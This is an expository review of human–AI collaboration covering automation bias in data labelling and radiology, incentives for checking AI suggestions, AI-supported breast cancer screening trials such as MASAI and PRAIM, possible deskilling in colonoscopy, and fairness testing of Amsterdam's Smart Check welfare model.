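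*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) describes an assistant that Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM built to help people sort messages from telecoms customers into 21 categories, such as complaints about the network. It uses a semi-supervised method called label spreading, which links similar messages and passes labels along those links from labelled messages to unlabelled ones. The labeller sees the five most likely categories, each with a bar showing its probability, and can open the full list with a "View More" button.

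Fifty-four experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in the experiment, with a bonus of two cents for each correct label. After 21 practice messages with feedback, each person labelled 79 more. One group had no help and saw all 21 categories in alphabetical order. Another used a weak assistant trained on 21 labelled messages, and a third used a strong assistant trained on 221, most of them chosen by active learning.

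| | No help | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's first suggestion correct | | 44% | 59% |
| Correct label among the five shown | | 86% | 94% |
| Labellers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Average time per message | 9.4 s | 8.8 s | 9.1 s |
| Time when labellers used the short list | | 6.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Time when they opened the full list | | 14.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Share of messages on which they opened it | | 29% | 17% |
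| Accuracy after opening it | | 66% | 60% |

Both assistants raised accuracy, but only the weak one's gain was statistically significant. They saved little time on average because the full list cancelled most of the time saved by the short list. The full list was sorted by probability, so its order changed with every message, and some participants wanted it alphabetical. Desmond and colleagues suggest showing an alphabetical list beside the five suggestions.

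Opening the full list is only a rough sign that the short list lacked the right label. The weak assistant left the right label off the short list for 14% of messages, but people opened the full list for 29%, so in at least half of those cases the short list already included it. The messages for which people opened the full list were probably harder too, which would explain some of the lower accuracy. Anyone who chose from a short list without the right label was bound to be wrong.

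Desmond and colleagues conclude that participants did not over-rely on the assistant, because they agreed with the strong one more often than with the weak one. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. When the first suggestion was wrong, labellers chose it 11% of the time with the weak assistant and 26% of the time with the strong one. So although the strong assistant made fewer mistakes, its mistakes ended up in about 11% of all labels, compared with about 6% for the weak assistant (calculated from the published rates). Some labellers might have made the same mistakes without help, so these figures are upper limits on the errors the assistants caused. The weak assistant was often wrong with high confidence, which may have taught people to distrust it and could explain the difference.

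*AI Assisted Data Labeling*, a conference demonstration, describes a similar system that moves from manual to assisted to automated labelling through a series of "readiness checkpoints". If such checkpoints measured how often labellers agreed with the assistant, labellers who copied its mistakes would make it look ready too soon, and people would stop checking its labels while it was still making those mistakes.

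### Checking passages instead of reading documents

A suggestion is easier to check if the evidence comes with it. *Optimising Human–Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2024) describes ELICIT, a tool for extracting facts from long criminal-justice documents. One task was to read judges' sentencing remarks in British murder cases and record, for example, whether the defendant had previous convictions. Several programs, from keyword search to language models, each pick out a passage and suggest an answer. A person reads the passages, opens more of the surrounding text if necessary, and decides.

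When shown one suggestion from each program, the person took 102 seconds per document on average, regardless of length. For documents of 4,000 words or more, this was about ten times faster than manual extraction. The person accepted a wrong answer in 5 of 260 cases, and precision was similar to that of manual extraction. The mistakes came from passages that were misleading out of context. In one passage, the judge declined to treat a lack of premeditation as a mitigating factor, and the person recorded "not premeditated". In the full remarks, the judge had found neither significant planning nor a mitigating lack of it.

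Recall was much worse, at 56%, because a person can only confirm what at least one program has found, as with the signatures in the planning software. Allowing each program three suggestions raised recall to 78% and the time to 227 seconds.

Butcher and colleagues also tried having the person check only the model's least confident answers. Saving 40% of the person's time this way lowered precision by about 20% and recall by about 10%, so on these documents the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which answers were safe to skip.

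The validators were co-authors of the paper, and one had also extracted answers by hand. This may partly explain the low error rate, but the speed-up is too large for it to explain. In the 2023 preprint by Butcher and colleagues, the annotators also report that the tool made the work less draining. One, who was labelling conversations between sex offenders and adults posing as children, was relieved to spend less time reading them.

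### Faster agreement on ambiguous video

Some cases have no agreed correct label. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 university volunteers to mark when each event in surveillance-style videos began and ended, what it was, and whether it was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five that already had a model's suggestions, which they could edit or delete. Six people labelled each of the 30 videos.

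Suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds. They also raised agreement between pairs of annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical labelling. But agreement with a consensus of all six annotators barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64.

Most of the extra agreement was about timing. The spread of end times for the same event fell from 2.10 to 1.21, while the variety of event labels, measured by entropy, stayed almost the same (1.18 and 1.17). Little is lost when a suggestion settles a one-second disagreement about when a fight stopped. Losing disagreement about whether it was a fight would be more serious, but there is little sign of that here.

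The editing records partly support this. Annotators accepted only 24% of suggested segments unchanged and gave 50% a different label, but they never deleted one. They may have corrected details while relying on the model to identify which parts of the video contained events.

The consensus is a weak test of anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement. It includes the annotation being tested, and on average three of the six annotators had seen the model's suggestions, so any shift the suggestions caused would move the consensus too. Gutiérrez and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out anchoring. Anchoring matters for methods that use experts' disagreement to find ambiguous cases, such as the one Khalin and colleagues tested on medical images. If the experts have all seen the same suggestion, they could agree on an ambiguous case and make it look clear.

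### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists follow wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

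| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall on the 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Two of the three groups scored lower, and the most experienced radiologists scored only slightly higher. They rejected many wrong suggestions, but also some correct ones.

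These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying them directly because the system was simulated. A hospital would probably not keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The radiologists also saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged without one.

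A later pilot study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, made that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. Among cancers the tool had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, again far more often than in normal use.

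In the radiology example, this result means that a radiologist who reviews the scan could still miss the tumour because the model did not mark it. A random audit could also miss the errors it is meant to count if auditors can see the model's output.

False marks seem to cause harm less consistently. When the tool raised a false alarm, Chen's readers wrongly recalled fewer patients than they had unaided. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 such readings.

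Checking only the label an expert chooses can also miss part of the effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes saw a wrong AI estimate of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management plan to follow the AI. A study that scored only the category would have counted those cases as successes.

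### Why a better model weakens the incentive to check

Over-reliance need not be a lapse of attention. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that it can be a sensible response to the way organisations pay labellers. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a labeller who checks its answer catches an error with probability q. The final label is then correct with probability

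1 − p(1 − q)

If the expert doesn't check the label, q is 0 and the label is correct with probability 1 − p. Checking raises that probability by only pq, and this gain shrinks as the AI improves.

IBM offered labellers a two-cent bonus for each correct label. The strong assistant's first suggestion was wrong 41% of the time, so catching every error would have earned a labeller about 0.8 cents more per message than copying. If the assistant were wrong only 1% of the time, the gain would be 0.02 cents. If a labeller values the effort of a careful check at half a cent, checking is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. To make it worthwhile in the second, the employer would have to raise the bonus to 50 cents per correct label, and would pay it on almost every label, including those from people who checked nothing.

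Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p when pay rises linearly with the number of correct labels. More elaborate schemes that depend only on whether finished labels are correct may slow this growth but can't stop it. These include random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other labellers.

They propose that the employer deliberately show a wrong AI answer in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of just over 10 cents makes the same half-cent check worthwhile. The average cost is about half a cent per task, whether the AI is wrong 41% of the time or 1%.

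Planted tasks have other drawbacks. Someone has to build each one and establish the right answer, and the task yields no new label because the employer already knows it. Labellers must also be unable to recognise planted tasks without checking them. Yin and colleagues suggest creating the tasks by altering the AI's output or by reusing its real past mistakes, which look more natural but are limited in number. They report that their full method, which also chooses which cases to label, cut the budget for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. Both figures come from an assumed formula for human effort, not from tests on people.

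The theory fits paid crowd workers better than radiologists, who have professional and legal reasons to look carefully whatever the bonus. It also leaves open whether checking is worth paying for. An unchecked AI that is wrong 1% of the time produces more accurate labels (99% correct) than one that is wrong 10% of the time with a labeller who catches 80% of its errors (98% correct). Checking the more accurate AI makes sense mainly where a rare error can do serious harm, as with a missed cancer.

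### The 2024 meta-analysis and later work

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to an MIT Sloan press release (2024), combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative work.

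Within that average, combinations tended to succeed where people were better than the AI to begin with, according to MIT Sloan's later account of the paper. The studies above fit this pattern. IBM's labellers were right 72% of the time alone and their assistants at most 59%, and together they did better than either. In Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, the model was more accurate than the people, and the combination was less accurate than the model alone. As models improve, more tasks will probably resemble the pretrial one.

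Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them can have involved current language models. Later work has not overturned the average result, but researchers have since examined more closely where the losses come from. The video study separates agreement about timing from agreement about meaning, and the eye-tracking study shows that readers were less attentive where the AI gave no warning. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, discussed below, compares ten forms of assistance on one task. In another 2026 test, assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

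### Judging first, hiding the label and planting errors

Asking experts to judge before they see the model's answer slightly improved accuracy in both of Green and Chen's settings. It also records their unaided judgement, so a hospital can count how often experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the suggestion. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes this design, with ten radiology residents reading each case alone and then reassessing it with the AI's output. The first judgement should cover the treatment as well as the label, because some trainees kept the right category but changed the plan. The drawback is that this takes longer, since the expert reads the case in full and then reviews it again.

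Hiding the model's suggested label keeps the expert's answer independent, but it gives up the help that a good suggestion provides. The way the model selects cases can also still influence the expert. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI sorts scans by risk, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call something suspicious, because their list contains more cancers than usual. A department could reduce this effect by mixing randomly drawn scans into the list without marking them.

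Planting errors among the suggested labels makes it possible to measure what share of mistakes experts catch while they still see suggestions. Auditors can use that share to correct their counts. In the legal example, experts' checks added 570 relevant documents to the model's count of 1,200. If the experts had seen the model's labels and caught only 80% of its errors, they would have added about 456, and the audit would have reported too few missed documents. Yin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number added by the share of errors that experts catch, which gives 570 again. The correction works only if experts catch planted errors as often as real ones. A hospital would also have to plant errors only in past cases with known outcomes, so that no false result could reach a current patient's record.

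The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports some milder suggestions from Dratsch, such as showing the system's confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Showing confidence would not help when the system is confidently wrong, as it was about the missed tumour.

In an audit, hiding the model's label is safest, because the expert's answer has to be independent of the model's and the sample is small enough for experts to read each case in full. In everyday work, a hospital could show suggestions on most scans and hide them on a random few. Once it knew the true diagnoses, it could compare the two groups to see whether the suggestions made its own radiologists more accurate.

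## Breast cancer screening trials in which AI allocates radiologists' readings

The screening software in these trials learned in advance, partly from scans with biopsy results. It does not learn from the radiologists who use it, so it is not semi-supervised at the point of use. The trials are relevant because they test with real patients whether a model should decide how much expert attention a case receives, whereas most of the experiments described so far used stored labels or simulated experts.

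European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and a model that could identify which mammograms need a second reading would save a lot of work.

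### How the Swedish trial divided the readings

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Lång and her colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the procedure had four steps:

1. A commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score.
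2. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region.
3. Readers knew the score from the start. They read the scan without any marks, then looked again with the software's marks on suspicious areas, which were available only for scores of 8 to 10.
4. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of scans. Readers had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

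A radiologist read every scan, so the model never cleared a woman by itself. Its score determined only whether a second radiologist also read the scan. The model would probably have given the missed tumour in the radiology example a low score, and a single radiologist would have read the scan knowing the score was low.

In earlier studies of stored scans, the same version of the software gave a score of 10 to 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of those found between screenings. More than half of the cancers that screening had missed were therefore in the group that would have one reader instead of two.

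The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the trial did not compare radiologists who were keen on AI with those who were sceptical of it. But they knew which group they were reading, and a radiologist who knows that nobody else will check a scan may read it more carefully.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

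In screening, "recall" means calling a woman back for more tests, so this section uses "sensitivity" for what earlier sections called recall, the share of cancers that screening finds. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.

Lång and colleagues first reported a safety check on about 80,000 women. Detection was higher with AI, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a clear difference in the full trial population, where screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). The final publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), added the cancers that appeared later.

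| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back (first 80,000 only) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Readings (first 80,000 only) | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The reduction in radiologists' work follows almost directly from the allocation rule. If nine in ten scans get one reading and one in ten gets two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The actual cut was 44%, because the count also includes meetings where two radiologists discuss difficult scans.

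The 16 radiologists did all the reading at one unit, on scans from one manufacturer's machines, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A clinic with less experienced staff might lose more by dropping the second reader. Many Swedish regions have nonetheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

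### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a screening that found nothing, either before the woman's next screening or within two years of her last. Interval cancers are the strongest available check on missed cases because counting them does not depend on anyone having suspected the scan. Cancers found at screening are counted only among women whom the radiologists called back. A woman with a missed tumour gets a normal result and no biopsy, so the data from that day do not distinguish her from a healthy woman.

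A screening scan has no reliable label at first, but some labels become available later because many missed tumours grow until they cause symptoms. These interval cancers count as misses whatever score the software gave the scan. A random audit by another radiologist would be quicker but could repeat the first one's mistake. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so counting them gives most weight to the misses that harm patients.

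Interval cancers are still an imperfect measure of how many cancers readers miss. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Many of the others may have been invisible or not yet present, in which case no reader could have detected them. A slow-growing tumour that readers missed may also go uncounted, because it can cause no symptoms until the next screening finds it. Interval cancers are also rare. There were 82 in MASAI's AI-supported group and 93 in its control group after two years of follow-up on more than 100,000 women.

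That makes the result less certain than Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", suggests. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading. The trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success as an interval cancer rate at most 20% higher than with double reading, given the work saved. The upper limit of 18% narrowly meets that test. The trial therefore supports dropping almost half the readings without many more interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI-supported reading reduces them.

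The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity can rise even if no fewer cancers appear after screening. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear before the next screening. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers appeared. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so the other 1.2 per 1,000 were presumably cancers that would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused any trouble. Earlier detection may save lives in the first case, but the second is overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment.

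*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Their invasiveness is some reassurance, but overdiagnosed cancers would usually be small and confined to the breast too. The interval cancers in the AI-supported group looked less dangerous, with 75 invasive cancers against 89 in the comparison group, and 38 larger or more advanced ones against 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

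### The German study and its second look

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, differed in that two radiologists read every scan independently, with or without AI. The software therefore changed what the radiologists knew and when they knew it, but not the number of readings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites and the 119 radiologists who read their scans.

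The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, has two features. It tags scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if it rates them very unlikely to show cancer, which it did for 57% of scans in the study. It also identifies the most suspicious 1.5%, but the radiologist first reads these without help. If the radiologist judges one of them normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. The radiologist can then change the judgement or keep it.

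This "safety net" requires radiologists to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. It alerts them only when the two answers differ, so they do not spend time on alerts that confirm their own readings.

Radiologists in the AI group saw the alert 2,233 times and changed their judgement 1,077 times. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That claim may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers. The published follow-up was too short to count interval cancers, so PRAIM has no equivalent of MASAI's main result.

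The "normal" tag, by contrast, shows the radiologist the model's assessment before they open the scan. Readers spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 seconds on the rest. Some of that difference would exist without the tag, because scans with nothing suspicious are quicker to read. The researchers could not time readings done without the software.

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may put automation bias to good use by discouraging needless call-backs. But it may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists using the software found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged "normal", or 0.13 per 1,000. Radiologists in the control group, who read without it, found 25 among 107,164 scans that the model rated the same way, or 0.23 per 1,000 (calculated from the published counts). The numbers are small and the groups were not random, so this could be chance.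 If the effect is real, the tags led radiologists to overlook about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after an alert.

### Radiologists who chose when to use the software

Eisemann and colleagues report 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative difference of 17.6%. This is weaker causal evidence than MASAI's because radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software.

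Some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in the Vara viewer, where they could go through them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the Vara viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because notes made in one program did not display well in the other. As a result, the choice of software was not random, and scans that were more likely to show cancer ended up in the control group.

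The researchers learned of this habit during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated the chance that each scan's readers would use the software, based on who the readers were and whether the model had tagged the scan "normal". They then gave the most weight to scans with a chance near one half, where the two groups are most alike. The table shows how much this adjustment matters.

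| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw counts | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women called back, raw counts | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment doubles the gain in cancers found and turns a large rise in call-backs into a slight fall. It is a sensible correction for a known bias, and the result held up when the researchers varied the method. In one check, they looked for an effect where none should exist and found a difference of 0.8%, though the interval was wide (−9.9% to 11.6%). But no adjustment can account for reasons that nobody recorded. If a radiologist opened a scan in one viewer, found it difficult and finished it in the other, the data would not show why. MASAI avoids this problem because a random number generator assigned the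 scans.

Overdiagnosis is a larger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. Screening with AI in PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which means abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The 7.8% increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

### Allocation or the marks on the screen

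MASAI changed the allocation of readings, the information on the screen and the call-back instructions, and compared their combined effect with double reading. It had no group in which the software allocated the readings without showing the radiologists any information.

The allocation reduced the workload, but it can hardly explain the extra cancers found. Nine scans in ten had one reader instead of two, and the remaining tenth had two, as every scan did in the other group. On its own, this should find slightly fewer cancers than double reading. The gain must therefore come mainly from what the AI showed the radiologists or from the instructions about the top 1%. The allocation may still have contributed if radiologists read the high-risk scans more alertly because they knew the scans were high-risk, or had more energy for them because they had less to read.

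In PRAIM, the 204 cancers found after an alert come to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is most of the adjusted gain in detection of 1.0 per 1,000. The alert selects a few scans for a second look, but it also shows the radiologist where to look.

Two other studies each made only some of MASAI's changes. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist read each scan with help from AI detection software, so there was no second reading to allocate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists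 in ScreenTrustCAD, with an interval from 0% to 9%. In AI-STREAM, assisted readings found 13.8% more than unassisted ones. Both gains are smaller than MASAI's 29%, but the countries, software and comparisons all differ. The review gives a pooled figure for the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions.

Direct estimates of the effect of selection alone come from calculations on past scans, and these calculations did not affect any patient's care. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the scans tagged "normal", readings would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. But this counts as lost only the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged scans. It omits any they overlooked, which matter most for a rule that leaves scans unread. *Artificial Intelligence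 as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a similar study of 30,724 Norwegian scans, in which sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

In a newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, AI allocates a scarce test, MRI, instead of radiologists' readings. The AI selected women whose mammograms looked clear but whose risk it rated as high. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among these women, the rate of "early detection failure" in those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate in those who did not. This is good evidence that MRI helps the women the AI selects. To show that the AI selects the right women, the researchers would also need to know how much MRI helps women chosen another way, such as at random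 or by breast density.

A trial could isolate the effect of allocation in mammography by adding two groups. In one, the software would choose which tenth of scans get a second reader, but radiologists would see none of its output. In the other, a random tenth of scans would get one. Any difference between the two groups would be due to the software's choice of cases. Such a trial would have to be larger than MASAI, because the difference would probably be a fraction of the 0.44 cancers per 1,000 that a second reading adds.

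### Unaided skill after working with AI

These arrangements all rely on radiologists to catch what the model misses. If regular use of AI makes radiologists worse at reading without it, that protection weakens over time, and a trial lasting a year or two may not show it. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that marks possible growths on the screen helps while it is running. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

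A Polish study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025 covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics began to use AI routinely and some afterwards. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A fall of that size would matter to patients if AI caused it, because higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

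The study had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so it cannot show that AI caused the difference between the two periods. Patients, staffing or workload may also have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

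| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23% (calculated from the published odds ratio), almost as large as the Polish fall. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the average of 17 months between those phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, which account for much of the software's benefit and which doctors might be most likely to stop looking for themselves.

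Neither study involved mammograms, and a radiologist studying a still image may respond differently from a doctor moving a camera. Loss of skill could also have affected MASAI's results, because the same radiologists read for both groups. Any decline in their unaided reading would have lowered detection in the standard group and made the AI look better. There is little sign of this, since that group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 over the whole trial. But those radiologists did about half of their sessions without AI, which may have kept them in practice. Radiologists at a clinic that uses the system for every scan would not get that practice.

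## A model that picked welfare applications for investigation in Amsterdam

Investigating a welfare application puts much of the burden on the applicant, whereas a second reading of a mammogram takes up a radiologist's time but barely affects the woman. Officials in Amsterdam can demand bank records, summon applicants to meetings and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

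In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a model it hoped would let it investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Caseworkers were screening every application and passing suspicious ones to investigators, and the model was meant to take over that screening. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

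Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and gave them the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. The main results matched the city's earlier figures, but some of the totals did not.

### From past investigations to a risk score

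Smart Check was an ordinary supervised model. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and did not use uninvestigated applications. But it selected the cases that people would examine next, so a later version trained on the results would have learned partly from cases that the earlier one had selected.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which in its basic form adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic:

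log(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here p is the risk score, b is a constant, and each x is one of 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets or the number of addresses on file. The model learns a curve f for each characteristic, so staff can see how much each raised or lowered a score. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

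Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. That threshold was probably too low for everyday use, because the training data didn't match the beneficiary population. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. If half of the training cases and 7% of new applications deserve investigation, and the two sets are otherwise alike, an application that scores 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The score means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, and multiplying by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the lower rate gives odds of about 0.096.

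*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes the human steps. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision. Unflagged applications went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them for investigation. A person therefore decided every application, much as a radiologist read every scan in the Swedish trial.

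### Fairness tests that disagreed

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
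| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, while the fourth suggests the opposite. The results conflict because the two groups had different rates of "investigation-worthy" labels, about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones (calculated from the table). When these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general equalise all the measures between the groups.

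Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate for people with a Western nationality, and men at a rate 14% higher than the rate for women.

The city then ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which few governments do. Their errors followed a different pattern, and they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often.

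### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the analysts gave more weight in training to Western applicants labelled "investigation-worthy" and less to non-Western applicants with that label. They did the reverse for applicants without the label.

In the textbook version of the method, each case gets a weight based on its group and its label. The weight is the number of cases that would have that combination if group and label were unrelated, divided by the number that actually have it. Suppose the training data held 1,000 Western applicants, 400 of them labelled "investigation-worthy", and 1,000 non-Western applicants, 600 of them with that label. If group and label were unrelated, each group would have 500 applicants with the label. Each of the 400 therefore counts as 1.25 cases (500/400) and each of the 600 as 0.83 (500/600). The model then learns from data in which both groups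 appear equally risky, so characteristics correlated with nationality become less useful for predicting the label.

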